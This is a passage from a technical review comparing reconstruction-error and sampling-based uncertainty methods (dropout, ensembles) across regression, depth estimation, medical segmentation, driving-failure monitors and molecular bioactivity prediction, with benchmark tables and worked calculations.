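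*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* argues that two categories are too few for everything researchers want to measure. How much uncertainty is reducible depends on the loss, the learning method and how new data is gathered. The paper recommends estimating the reduction expected from a realistic amount of new data instead of an unlimited amount. In its experiments, mutual information was a poor estimate of the long-run reduction in uncertainty, worse than total entropy, yet it was better for choosing examples to label. The suggested explanation is that mutual information reflects how much the next few examples would reduce uncertainty about the model's weights.

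Jiménez and colleagues keep the term epistemic uncertainty but ask researchers to state which sources of it a method captures. For safety-critical uses, they recommend checking for systematic error on held-out data, combining several methods, and treating estimates from sampling as lower bounds. Reconstruction error is neither a lower nor an upper bound, because noise and texture can raise it above the task model's epistemic uncertainty, and it can fall below that uncertainty when an image is reconstructed well but the task model hasn't learned to handle it.

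## Accuracy and cost on the same benchmarks

Lolla and colleagues, who developed the Capsa software, made the most direct comparison of reconstruction error with sampling. They tested a VAE, dropout and an ensemble on eight regression datasets and on depth estimation. They presented Capsa at a workshop in 2022 and published the comparison in 2023.

### Eight regression datasets

The datasets come from a public collection at the University of California, Irvine (UCI). Each task is to predict one number from a few others, for example the strength of concrete from its ingredients. The table gives full results for three of the eight datasets, with the typical size of the prediction error (RMSE) and the NLL. Lower is better for both.

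| Dataset | Measure | Dropout | VAE | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | RMSE | 2.449 ± 0.134 | 2.323 ± 0.117 | 2.589 ± 0.113 |
| | NLL | 2.282 ± 0.03 | 2.497 ± 0.047 | 2.253 ± 0.056 |
| Concrete strength | RMSE | 6.628 ± 0.286 | 6.382 ± 0.101 | 6.456 ± 0.846 |
| | NLL | 3.427 ± 0.042 | 3.361 ± 0.016 | 3.139 ± 0.115 |
| Energy use of buildings | RMSE | 1.661 ± 0.090 | 1.377 ± 0.091 | 1.349 ± 0.175 |
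| | NLL | 2.120 ± 0.022 | 1.999 ± 0.113 | 1.395 ± 0.066 |

The ensemble had the lowest NLL on all eight datasets, although its lead over dropout on the Boston data was smaller than the stated errors. On the energy data, its NLL was 0.60 lower than the VAE's, so on average it gave the true outcomes about 1.8 times the probability density that the VAE did. The VAE had a lower NLL than dropout on four datasets and a higher one on the other four.

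The VAE had a lower RMSE than dropout on seven of the eight datasets, and on the eighth all the errors round to zero. Since NLL depends on both the prediction and the variance, the VAE's variances must have been worse than dropout's on the datasets where it had a lower RMSE but a higher NLL.

A simple yardstick shows how much worse. Suppose a network reports the same standard deviation for every input, equal to its RMSE. Including the constant that the earlier formula for NLL left out, its average NLL is

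$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi\,\mathrm{RMSE}^2) + \tfrac{1}{2} \approx \ln(\mathrm{RMSE}) + 1.42$$

For the VAE on the energy data this gives 1.74, which is better than the 2.00 it achieved. For the ensemble it gives 1.72, which is worse than the 1.40 it achieved. The pattern holds on all seven datasets with a usable RMSE: the VAE did worse than a constant variance would have done, and the ensemble did better. Dropout did better than a constant only on the Boston data. (The calculation uses the published averages and assumes that the published NLLs include the constant.)

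### From reconstruction error to a variance

The VAE's poor NLLs may come from the way Lolla and colleagues converted its score into a variance for the outcome. If a dataset listed house prices in dollars instead of thousands of dollars, that variance would have to be a million times larger, but the reconstruction error would be the same.

The paper doesn't explain the conversion. It lists the mean squared error between input and reconstruction as the VAE's uncertainty, and one of its methods for combining the VAE with dropout takes a weighted sum of their variances. Both details suggest that reconstruction error served as a variance, but the paper gives no scale for it.

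One reasonable conversion would be

$$\sigma^2(x) = a + b\,e(x)$$

where $e(x)$ is the reconstruction error and held-out examples determine $a$ and $b$. If reconstruction error carried no information about the outcome, the fit would set $b$ close to zero and leave a constant variance. A VAE converted in this way should therefore rarely do much worse than the yardstick. The published figures are evidence against the VAE score as Capsa used it in 2023, and weaker evidence against reconstruction error in general.

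Lolla and colleagues also combined the VAE with dropout on the same datasets and reported that the NLL fell "drastically for most datasets" compared with the VAE alone. It fell on five of the eight datasets and rose on three. The largest fall was from 2.637 to 2.081, on the yacht hull resistance data. The combination also had a lower NLL than dropout alone on seven datasets, though by only 0.001 on one of them. The ensemble had the lowest NLL on all eight.

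### Depth estimation

In the second test, which was closer to the intended use, Lolla and colleagues trained a network to estimate the distance of every pixel from a single colour image. The training data were about 27,000 pairs of images and depth maps of indoor scenes from NYU Depth V2. They mixed images of new indoor scenes with street scenes from ApolloScapes, a driving dataset, and measured how well each uncertainty score separated the two.

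| Method | AUROC | Depth error (test loss) |
|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.8855 ± 0.0361 | 0.0027 |
| Dropout | 0.9986 ± 0.0026 | 0.0027 |
| Ensemble | 0.9989 ± 0.0018 | 0.0023 |
| VAE plus dropout | 0.9988 ± 0.0024 | 0.0027 |
| Single network with a variance output | 0.9798 ± 0.0118 | 0.0036 |

The VAE ranked about 11% of the pairs of indoor and street images in the wrong order, compared with less than 0.2% for dropout and the ensemble. That gap is about three times the VAE's stated error, so it is probably real.

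In the paper's results table, the AUROCs of dropout, the ensemble and the combination of VAE and dropout differ by at most 0.0003, while their stated errors are around 0.002, so adding the VAE to dropout made no measurable difference to detection. The ensemble's AUROC is nominally the highest, and its depth estimates were the most accurate. At least one other epistemic method also had a lower NLL than the combination's 0.093. These results don't support the first part of the caption's claim that the combination "outperforms all other epistemic methods and is more efficient".

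The test also reveals little about the best methods, because living rooms and streets are easy to tell apart. Even the variance output of a single network, which should represent noise, reached 0.98. A harder test would use indoor scenes from another camera or country. The experiment also doesn't include the correlation between each image's score and its depth error, which a user would need to decide whether to trust a depth map. The street images do show that the VAE can miss a large, obvious change that the other methods detect.

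### Failed segmentations in medical scans

Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation*, tested directly whether scores predict mistakes. Segmentation produces a mask marking which pixels of a scan belong to an organ or tumour. They measured each mask's error as 1 minus its Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and correct masks divided by their combined size.

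Disagreement was measured by averaging the Dice score over every pair of masks from five networks, or from ten dropout passes. The VAE, unlike Capsa's, was trained to reconstruct correct masks, and its reconstruction loss on a predicted mask served as that mask's score. It never received the scan, so the score reflected only the mask's shape.

They judged the scores by the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). To compute it, one accepts cases one at a time, from most to least trusted, records the mean error of the accepted cases at each step, and averages these means. Suppose three masks have errors of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. Accepting them in that order gives mean errors of 0.1, 0.15 and 0.3, for an AURC of 0.18. The reverse order gives an AURC of 0.43. Lower is better, and the table shows AURC multiplied by 100.

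| Score | Brain tumour | Brain tumour (2D) | Covid lesions | Heart | Kidney tumour | Prostate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | 10.5 | 7.6 | 24.0 | 11.8 | 8.4 | 23.0 |
| Dropout disagreement | 11.3 | 8.1 | 25.1 | 12.8 | 8.9 | 24.8 |
| VAE loss on the ensemble's mask | 22.5 | 12.0 | 37.4 | 19.3 | 14.7 | 25.8 |
| Average pixel entropy of the ensemble | 16.6 | 8.9 | 33.1 | 13.8 | 14.3 | 23.4 |

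Ensemble disagreement was best on every dataset, and dropout was nearly as good. The methods in the first, third and fourth rows score the same masks, so the differences between their results come only from the ranking. The VAE did worse on all six datasets than simply averaging the entropy of the ensemble's predictions over the pixels.

The VAE may have done badly on brain tumours because a wrong mask can have a normal shape and a correct mask of an odd tumour can have a strange one. But it also did badly on hearts, which have regular shapes. The experiment doesn't show how the reconstruction error of the scan itself would have performed.

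Zenk and colleagues also tested Mahalanobis distance in the segmentation network's features. It was the best out-of-distribution detector on most of the datasets but not among the best at finding failed masks. A high AUROC on street scenes is therefore weak evidence that a method can identify which depth maps are wrong.

Ensemble disagreement also missed some failures. On one kidney scan, the members produced similar masks that all included tissue outside the kidneys. A score based on disagreement also requires an ensemble or repeated passes, which a user with only one finished network may not have. *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection* (2026) notes this requirement but includes one such score among its comparison methods.

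### Faults in a simulated spacecraft

A more recent independent test found almost no difference between reconstruction error and disagreement. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) used LunarLander, a simulation in which a trained network lands a small spacecraft by choosing which engine to fire. They introduced nine kinds of fault a third of the way through each test flight, including noisy sensors, delayed readings and a stuck engine control. They fitted every detector to 30 normal flights and tested it on 20 flights per fault.

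One detector was an autoencoder that used its reconstruction error as the score. Another was an ensemble of networks that predict the spacecraft's next state, each trained on a resample of the data, and its score was how much their predictions disagreed. Neither measures the uncertainty of the network that flies the spacecraft. The figures are averages over the nine faults.

| Detector | AUROC | False alarms when catching 95% of faulty steps | Steps until the alarm |
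|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder error | 0.705 | 66.8% | 130 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 64.2% | 132 |
| Ensemble prediction error | 0.874 | 37.8% | 272 |

A gap of 0.015 in AUROC, measured with one simulation and one trained pilot, is too small to show which detector is better. The first two detectors would be unusable at a threshold that catches 95% of faulty steps, because both would raise false alarms on roughly two thirds of normal steps.

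The third detector combines sampling with an error score. It draws many predictions of the next state from an ensemble and measures the distance from the actual next state to the nearest prediction. Its advantage over disagreement probably comes from using the actual outcome. If a fault changes how the spacecraft moves while its position and speed still look ordinary, the networks can agree on a wrong prediction. The method works only where the true outcome is known soon afterwards, which is rare in medical diagnosis. The detector was also slow to raise an alarm, because Mittag and colleagues set its threshold at the highest score seen on held-out normal steps.

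In flights without faults, ensemble disagreement tended to rise with time, while the autoencoder's error did not. Comparing late faulty steps with early normal ones would therefore have made the ensemble look better than it was. Mittag and colleagues avoided this by comparing faulty and normal flights at the same time step.

### What each method costs

Let the task model have $P$ parameters and the VAE's extra decoder $Q$. The ensemble has $M$ members and dropout uses $T$ passes.

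| Method | Networks trained | Parameters stored | Computation per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task model alone | 1 | $P$ | 1 pass |
| VAE attached to the task model | 1 with a decoder | $P + Q$ | 1 pass and the decoder |
| Separate VAE | Task model and VAE | $P$ and the whole VAE | 1 pass through each |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 | $P$ | $T$ passes |
| Deep ensemble | $M$ | $M \times P$ | $M$ passes |
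| Attached VAE with dropout | 1 with a decoder | $P + Q$ | $T$ passes, each with the decoder |

For example, take a task model with 10 million parameters and a decoder with 8 million that takes 80% as long to run. An ensemble of five stores 50 million parameters and takes five passes per prediction. Dropout with $T = 20$ stores only 10 million but takes 20 passes. The attached VAE stores 18 million and takes the equivalent of 1.8 passes. Running the passes in parallel reduces the waiting time but not the computation. With dropout, computing the layers before the first dropout layer only once can save some computation.

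Lolla and colleagues published training times for the regression datasets. On Kin8nm, a robot-arm dataset, training took 857 seconds for the ensemble, 457 for the VAE with dropout, 440 for the VAE and 311 for dropout. Across the eight datasets, the ensemble took 1.5 to 2 times as long as the VAE, and the VAE took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long as dropout. Capsa trains the ensemble's members in parallel, so the elapsed time probably understates the ensemble's computation. The paper doesn't give the number of members.

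Training time also excludes the repeated passes dropout needs for each prediction. On Kin8nm, dropout trained 546 seconds faster than the ensemble. If one pass took 10 milliseconds, 20 dropout passes would take 0.15 seconds longer than five ensemble passes, which would cancel out the shorter training time after about 3,600 predictions. A model processing video at 30 frames a second would make that many predictions in two minutes. For a model that makes a few hundred predictions a year, the shorter training time would matter more.

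### Cheaper forms of sampling

Most of the compute and memory an ensemble uses goes into training and storing complete networks, so several methods try to get different predictions from shared weights. In Chan and colleagues' method, one network generates the weights of another. Training it on CT scans took 49 minutes, compared with 441 for a ten-member ensemble and 47 for dropout. The method's reconstructions were about as good as the ensemble's, with a signal-to-noise ratio 0.21 decibels higher but a slightly lower score for structural similarity.

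Each method drew 1,000 samples per scan from diffusion models. Prediction times were nearly the same, at 3.2 minutes per scan for the generated networks, 3.3 for the ensemble and 3.7 for dropout. The new method saved training time but would still be too slow for a user who needs an answer in milliseconds.

*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) compares deep ensembles and dropout with several other methods that take little compute. In BatchEnsemble, all members share one weight matrix, and each member rescales its rows and columns. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs needs one million shared weights and 2,000 more per member, so five members need about 1.01 million weights instead of 5 million. DropConnect switches off individual weights rather than whole units. A last-layer Laplace approximation samples only the weights of the last layer, so the rest of the network runs once.

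Early-exit ensembles take predictions from several depths of one network. *Beyond a Single Signal* (2026) credits the method to Qendro and colleagues and reports that they found its uncertainty estimates better calibrated than those of either dropout or deep ensembles. It also cites Durasov and colleagues, who attribute dropout's weaker results to its predictions being too strongly correlated.

Methods that need less compute can also be less accurate, as Ebert, Catalan Aragall and colleagues (2026) found in *Comparison of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They compared five methods, not including reconstruction error, on an autoencoder that helps replace a compute-intensive simulation of fluid flow. A good uncertainty score would let the user return to the full simulation for unfamiliar flows. The table gives each method's AUROC for three kinds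 of unfamiliar input.

| Method | Same flow, new region | Different kind of flow | Random values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of six | 0.952 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Gaussian process on the codes | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Evidential learning | 0.615 | 0.718 | 0.783 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.610 | 0.550 | 0.649 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.485 | 0.004 | 0.683 |

Dropout was barely better than guessing on the different kind of flow. Ebert and colleagues had chosen a dropout rate of only 0.001 to keep the predictions accurate, so a layer of 1,000 units would lose one unit per pass on average. To save time, they applied the Laplace approximation to at most 30 weights in the last layer, and it ranked nearly every example of the different flow as more familiar than the reference data.

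The Gaussian process measures how far an input's code lies from the training codes, and evidential learning trains the network to output its own uncertainty. Both predicted faster than the ensemble. But Ebert and colleagues tuned the Gaussian process to separate familiar from unfamiliar data, so its near-perfect scores are probably too high.

The full system adds a recurrent network that predicts how the autoencoder's codes change over time, and there the ensemble's AUROC fell to 0.541, 0.574 and 0.720. The recurrent networks had all learned from one autoencoder's codes, so they didn't match the codes of the other autoencoders. Ebert and colleagues expect that training each recurrent network with its own autoencoder would make the ensemble more consistent. This would require training a separate copy of every part of the system for each ensemble member.

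## Tests in driving and drug discovery

Most of the benchmarks so far score each prediction separately. In driving, one bad steering angle rarely matters, because the network can correct it on the next frame. A warning is useful if it comes before a series of bad angles takes the car off the road. In drug discovery, a chemist has to make or buy the molecule and test it to learn whether a prediction was right, so a confident mistake can waste weeks of work.

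### SelfOracle

*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco and Calzana, 2019) introduced SelfOracle, an autoencoder that monitors the front camera of a simulated car. SelfOracle has no access to the steering network and is connected to it only in that both learn from pictures of the same tracks. Kent later used the same separate-autoencoder design.

The method has three steps:

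1. The researchers drove ten laps on each of three tracks in sunny weather and trained the autoencoder to reconstruct the 124,638 camera images.
2. They fitted a gamma distribution to the reconstruction errors on these images and set the threshold so that 5% (or 1%) of the distribution lay above it.
3. For each new frame, they averaged the errors of the last few frames and compared the result with the threshold, so that one odd frame would not raise an alarm.

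In one case the fitted parameters were $\alpha = 15$ and $\beta = 392$, which give an average error of $15/392 = 0.038$. For a false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold is about 0.065.

Stocco and Calzana tested SelfOracle with three steering networks in Udacity's driving simulator. Each network drove two laps of each track in sunshine and in seven altered conditions, which combined rain, snow, fog and a cycle of day and night. The intensity of these conditions rose and fell during the drive. A failure meant that the car crashed or left the road. An alarm counted as a successful prediction only if it came in a three-second window that ended more than four seconds before the failure. There were 526 such windows.

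| Monitor | Failures predicted | False alarms, altered conditions | False alarms, sunshine |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE, 5% threshold | 77.0% | 11.9% | 4.6% |
| VAE, 1% threshold | 55.9% | 5.2% | 0.2% |
| Autoencoder with one hidden layer, 5% threshold | 72.4% | 10.6% | 5.2% |
| Network that predicts each frame from earlier ones, 5% threshold | 9.8% | 0.7% | 0% |
| DeepRoad, 5% threshold | 32.7% | 9.7% | 5.4% |

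DeepRoad, an earlier method, compares each image with the training images using features from a pretrained image classifier. The VAE detected more than twice as many failures as DeepRoad at a similar false-alarm rate, but Stocco and Calzana wrote their own version of DeepRoad because its code was not public.

The fourth monitor ranked the windows nearly as well as the VAE did, with an AUROC of 0.915 compared with 0.924. But its threshold was much too high, so it missed nine failures in ten.

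A false-alarm rate of 4.6% per three-second window means roughly one false alarm a minute in good weather. At the stricter threshold, the rate falls to about one every 25 minutes, but the VAE then misses 44% of the failures. In the altered conditions, the 5% threshold produced 405 correct alarms and 1,027 false ones. Many of the false alarms came when the car stayed on the road in weather absent from the training data. A measure of epistemic uncertainty should be high in such weather, even when no failure follows.

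Predictions hardly got worse when Stocco and Calzana required the alarm to come about six seconds before the failure. They had expected a decline, and they suggest there was little because the altered tracks looked abnormal nearly all the time. If so, SelfOracle mostly detected bad weather, which made failures more likely, and its alarms would have given little indication of when the car was about to leave the road.

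### Ensembles and dropout in the same simulator

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compared sampling with SelfOracle, an earlier method that Tonella and Stocco had both worked on. The sampling score was the variance of the steering angle, either across separately trained networks or across dropout passes. The comparison also included ThirdEye, which scores maps of the image regions that most influence the steering network.

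The recordings contained 265 failures across three sets. One set used the same kinds of extreme weather as the SelfOracle study, and another used milder rain, fog and snow. In the third, the weather was sunny but the steering network was faulty, for example because it had been inadequately trained.

The table gives precision (the share of alarms that preceded a failure), followed by recall (the share of failures that had an alarm). Both are percentages, averaged over alarms one, two and three seconds ahead.

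| Method | Extreme weather | Moderate weather | Faulty networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, 32 passes | 22 / 96 | 26 / 83 | 63 / 95 |
| Ensemble of 5 | 42 / 100 | 91 / 89 | 100 / 92 |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100 / 100 | 91 / 90 | 98 / 93 |
| SelfOracle | 72 / 95 | 44 / 84 | 65 / 57 |
| ThirdEye | 19 / 94 | 12 / 75 | 43 / 95 |

Grewal and colleagues combined precision $P$ and recall $R$ into one score that gives recall much more weight, because a missed failure is worse than a false alarm:

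$$F_3 = \frac{10PR}{9P + R}$$

The average $F_3$ over all three sets was 90% for an ensemble of five networks, 94% for an ensemble of 50, 76% for dropout and 75% for SelfOracle. The ensembles differed from SelfOracle by a statistically significant margin, but dropout did not.

Grewal and colleagues conclude that ensembles outperformed SelfOracle "under all conditions", but only the ensemble of 50 did. In extreme weather, SelfOracle's $F_3$ was 92%, compared with 87% for ensembles of five and ten, and more than half of the small ensembles' alarms were false. The jump in precision from 42% with ten networks to 100% with 50 is suspicious. The evaluation included only one sunny drive per set, so a few stretches of road may have determined much of the precision.

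The results don't give a false-alarm rate. Grewal and colleagues write in one place that they counted false alarms in sunny drives and in another that they measured precision in abnormal conditions. They report each method at its best threshold. They chose the sampling configurations from dozens they had tried, but ran SelfOracle in only one. The choice of threshold can't explain all of sampling's advantage over SelfOracle, because ensembles did well at every threshold.

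Recall fell as the warning time increased. For alarms one, two and three seconds before a failure, it averaged 100%, 97% and 84% for the ensemble of five, 98%, 95% and 83% for dropout, and 94%, 79% and 64% for SelfOracle. The car drove at 30 miles an hour, so it covered about 40 metres in three seconds. Grewal and colleagues cite earlier simulator experiments in which that was enough to avoid a failure.

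### Faulty networks and small changes

SelfOracle did worst on the faulty networks. Its recall was 82% one second before a failure but only 41% three seconds before. These networks drove in familiar sunny weather, so the camera image became unusual only as the car drifted towards the edge of the road.

Squared error responds weakly to such a drift. In the earlier example, the average error was 0.038 and the threshold was 0.065. If snow changes half of the pixel values by 0.3 in a way the autoencoder can't reproduce, it adds $0.5 \times 0.3^2 = 0.045$ to the error, enough for an alarm. A drift that changes 2% of the values by the same amount adds only 0.0018. But a steering network depends on the position of the lane, so even a small drift can make the members of an ensemble disagree.

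Grewal and colleagues interpret the result for faulty networks as evidence that sampling measures a network's internal uncertainty, but their design supports this only weakly. They used existing recordings of faulty networks driving and built their ensembles from new networks that could complete several laps without a mishap. The ensembles therefore seem to have measured how unusual the view was for healthy networks, not what the faulty driver had failed to learn. An ensemble of networks trained on the same inadequate data might have agreed on the same wrong steering angle.

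### Costs when the task model is small

An ensemble of five networks was also faster than the autoencoder, taking 2.5 milliseconds per image compared with 12.8 for SelfOracle. Running 32 dropout passes took 13.6 milliseconds, and an ensemble of 50 networks took 17.7. Ensembles are usually slower than autoencoders, but each steering network took up only 4.7 megabytes and the computer ran them in parallel. An ensemble of large networks would not have this advantage.

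The methods ranked differently by memory use. Dropout needed 635 megabytes, the ensemble of 50 needed 1.37 gigabytes and SelfOracle needed 27.6 gigabytes. SelfOracle's total is far more than a small VAE should need, so it probably results more from the software than from reconstruction error as a method.

The measurements also don't include training, which takes more computation with each member added to an ensemble. In this simulator, networks with a dropout rate above 40% couldn't complete a lap.

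### Full driving systems and real roads

Steering along an empty track is much simpler than driving in traffic. *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) tested a monitor inspired by SelfOracle on Apollo, a full driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, in the CARLA simulator. Apollo has separate modules that detect obstacles, predict their movements, plan a path and control the car. The monitor's autoencoder reconstructed the messages from these modules instead of camera images. It trained on frames without collisions.

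In one scenario, other cars cut in on a highway, and in the other, the car crossed an intersection without traffic lights in its favour. The monitors had to identify frames from the last three seconds before a collision. The table gives the AUROC.

| Monitor | Highway | Intersection |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder error | 0.579 | 0.714 |
| Time to collision, from distance and speed | 0.558 | 0.857 |
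| Network trained on frames before collisions | 0.774 | 0.918 |

At thresholds chosen for a 5% false-alarm rate, the autoencoder caught 11% of the dangerous frames on the highway and 23% at the intersection. The network trained on collisions caught 49% and 65%.

Counting whole drives instead of frames overstates the autoencoder's performance. On the highway, it raised at least one alarm in 24 of the 25 drives that ended in a collision. But only 32% of the drives with an alarm ended in a collision, compared with 33% of all drives, so an alarm did not help predict which drives would crash. At the intersection, the autoencoder gave a median warning of 3.7 seconds and missed 17 of 99 collisions.

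This is probably because dangerous traffic is sometimes familiar. One car braking sharply and another changing lanes may each produce ordinary messages, and only the combination leads to a crash. Cheng and colleagues didn't test an ensemble or dropout. Either might have had the same difficulty if all the sampled networks made the same wrong prediction of the other car's movement.

Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, used recordings from real roads to study one network that maps the lanes around the car and another that plans the car's path. They measured how improbable each network's internal features were under a distribution fitted to features from the training data. The study used neither reconstruction error nor sampling, but it tests whether a task model's internal features help to predict its mistakes.

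A frame counted as a failure for the lane network if the predicted lanes were off by more than half a metre on average. The unfamiliarity of the internal features predicted these failures with an AUROC of at most 0.729. A second network, trained on the same kind of features to predict the failures directly, reached 0.780. A monitor that received only the predicted lanes reached 0.825, and adding the internal features lowered this to 0.811.

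The path planner gave a similar result. Its internal features predicted large errors with an AUROC of 0.868, but 24 numbers describing the driving command, the car's motion and the planned path reached 0.924. Because Advani and colleagues computed the error from the planned path, they repeated the test with other failures, such as contact with the edge of the road. Internal features again gave no clear improvement.

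These results weaken one argument for attaching a decoder to the task model. The internal features contain information about failures, but the outputs can contain as much or more. Learning from past mistakes, as Lahlou and colleagues' error predictor does, also helped more than measuring unfamiliarity.

### How chemists judge unfamiliar molecules

A bioactivity classifier predicts whether a molecule will act on a particular protein. It learns from molecules that chemists have already tested, but its users want to find new kinds of active molecules, so they need to know how different a molecule can be from the training molecules before they can no longer trust the prediction.

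The simplest measure is chemical similarity. Software lists the small structural features in each molecule, such as particular rings and chains, and divides the number that two molecules share by the number that occur in either. If two molecules have 30 features each and share 20, the similarity is $20/40 = 0.5$. Like the error of a separate VAE, this number doesn't depend on what the classifier has learned. Filtering by similarity can also reject the new molecules that a chemist is looking for.

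A classifier's own confidence can also be used to estimate uncertainty, but it can fail badly. *Can Molecular Foundation Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tests confidence on molecules whose scaffold, the central framework of rings, did not occur in training. The top class probability detected the new scaffolds with an AUROC of 0.677 on one dataset but 0.408 on another, which concerns activity against HIV. On the HIV dataset, the model was highly confident about almost all the new molecules.

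Sampling has had moderate success on a related test. In *Adapting Evidential Neural Networks to Test-Time Neighbor Fusion Improves Molecular Property Prediction* (2026), the variance across dropout passes detected molecules with new scaffolds with an AUROC of 0.675 for BACE, an enzyme linked to Alzheimer's disease. A network trained to output its own epistemic uncertainty reached 0.445, so it tended to assign higher uncertainty to the familiar molecules than to the new ones.

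The paper attributes this to families of closely related molecules in the training data that had very different potencies. The network was uncertain about many familiar molecules because their potency was hard to predict, while the new scaffolds belonged to more uniform families. On CDK2, another enzyme, the same score reached 0.603. A score based on the task can therefore be high for well-sampled but difficult molecules, just as reconstruction error can be high for a well-sampled but complicated image.

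### A network that predicts and reconstructs

Van Tilborg and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular deep learning at the edge of chemical space*, use a joint model that predicts whether a molecule is bioactive and also reconstructs the molecule. They call the reconstruction loss "unfamiliarity". A high value indicates that the molecule lies outside what the model has learned. The model is similar to Capsa and to the 2018 driving controller, which also used one network for both tasks.

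Reconstruction works differently for a molecule than for a photograph. In SMILES, a standard notation, a molecule is a line of text, and ethanol is CCO: two carbon atoms and an oxygen atom, with the hydrogen atoms left out. For a line of $n$ symbols, a typical reconstruction loss is

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(x_i \mid z)$$

where $p(x_i|z)$ is the probability that the decoder gives to the correct symbol at position $i$. If it gives the three symbols of ethanol probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, the loss is 0.14. Replacing the oxygen with bromine gives CCBr. A decoder that has rarely seen bromine might give the last symbol a probability of only 0.01, and the loss rises to 1.6.

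Text that encodes a molecule has no sensor noise, and one wrong symbol means a different molecule. But the reconstruction loss still covers the whole molecule, including parts that may not affect its activity. A complex ring system can also be hard to reconstruct even if the training data contain many examples. The earlier objections about irrelevant detail and complexity therefore apply here too, though probably less strongly.

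Van Tilborg and colleagues report that, across more than 30 bioactivity datasets, unfamiliarity identified out-of-distribution molecules and reliably predicted the classifier's performance. The second finding matters more, because the earlier tests on medical scans showed that a score can detect out-of-distribution inputs well but predict performance poorly. They also report that, in large collections of molecules very different from the training data, unfamiliarity revealed patterns that traditional methods missed.

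An unfamiliarity score can predict how well a classifier performs on a group of molecules without identifying its individual mistakes. Suppose the classifier is correct for 90% of the most familiar molecules and 65% of the least familiar ones. The score then predicts performance well, and a chemist has good reason to prefer the familiar group. But most predictions in the unfamiliar group are still correct, and the score alone can't show which ones are wrong.

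### The laboratory test

The March 2025 preprint presents the analysis of existing datasets. The August 2025 version adds a laboratory test, in which Van Tilborg and colleagues used unfamiliarity to screen molecules for two kinases. Kinases are enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other molecules, and many cancer drugs block them. The screen found seven compounds with low micromolar potency and limited similarity to the training molecules.

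Compounds with low micromolar potency work at concentrations of a few millionths of a mole per litre. Finished kinase drugs are often about a thousand times more potent, so these compounds are starting points for further chemistry. Their limited similarity to the training molecules is more interesting, because a filter based on chemical similarity would probably have discarded them even though the model could make useful predictions about such molecules.

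The test checked each prediction against a real enzyme, which no simulator can do. But the number of hits shows only that the whole procedure can find active compounds, because the classifier's predictions, the choice of library and the chemists' judgement can all contribute to a hit. Isolating the effect of unfamiliarity requires a comparison with molecules selected from the same library using another score.

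Even with such a comparison, chance can strongly affect the results of a small screen. Suppose researchers use each of two scores to select 20 molecules, and find seven hits in the first group and three in the second. If the scores were equally good and the ten hits fell randomly between the two groups, the first group would still get seven or more about 14% of the time, so the difference would be encouraging but not conclusive.

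In the simulator, by contrast, Grewal and colleagues had 265 failures, enough to show clearly that SelfOracle missed many failures of faulty networks that ensembles caught. But they chose the causes of those failures, and the snow was a computer-generated cloud of particles. A monitor that recognises artificial snow may react differently to a dirty lens or low winter sun. The recordings that Advani and colleagues used fall between the two designs because the roads were real, but the failures were errors in predicted lanes and paths, not crashes.

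### Why the results differ

The difference in results may be partly because the joint molecular model uses one network for prediction and reconstruction, whereas SelfOracle has no connection to the steering network. But sharing an encoder isn't enough, because Capsa's attached VAE was worse than dropout and ensembles at separating indoor scenes from streets.

The type of input may matter more. Molecular data contain no weather, lighting or scenery, so more of the reconstruction loss should come from structure that matters for the prediction. But the autoencoder that Cheng and colleagues tested also received compact data without scenery, and it performed poorly. Its input messages described what each part of the driving system was doing, but the danger depended on how several cars would move next. Removing irrelevant detail helps only if the remaining input is unusual when the task model is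 likely to fail.

Results from the two fields agree better once the cause of the failure is taken into account. Extreme weather and new kinds of molecule both make the input unfamiliar, and reconstruction error gave useful warnings in both cases. It worked less well in milder weather, where SelfOracle missed more failures and a larger share of its alarms were false. When a faulty network drove in sunshine, or ordinary traffic led to a collision, the input could look familiar until shortly before the failure.

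The task-based scores also differed in quality. The steering networks learned a fairly smooth relation from more than 32,000 images, so they could agree closely on familiar views and disagree on strange ones. In the BACE data, potency varied erratically within familiar families of molecules, so one network's uncertainty was a poor guide to novelty. Reconstruction error has an advantage there because it doesn't depend directly on how erratic the outcome is. For the same reason, it can fail to flag a familiar-looking molecule from one of these families, which the decoder can rebuild easily but the classifier may well get wrong.
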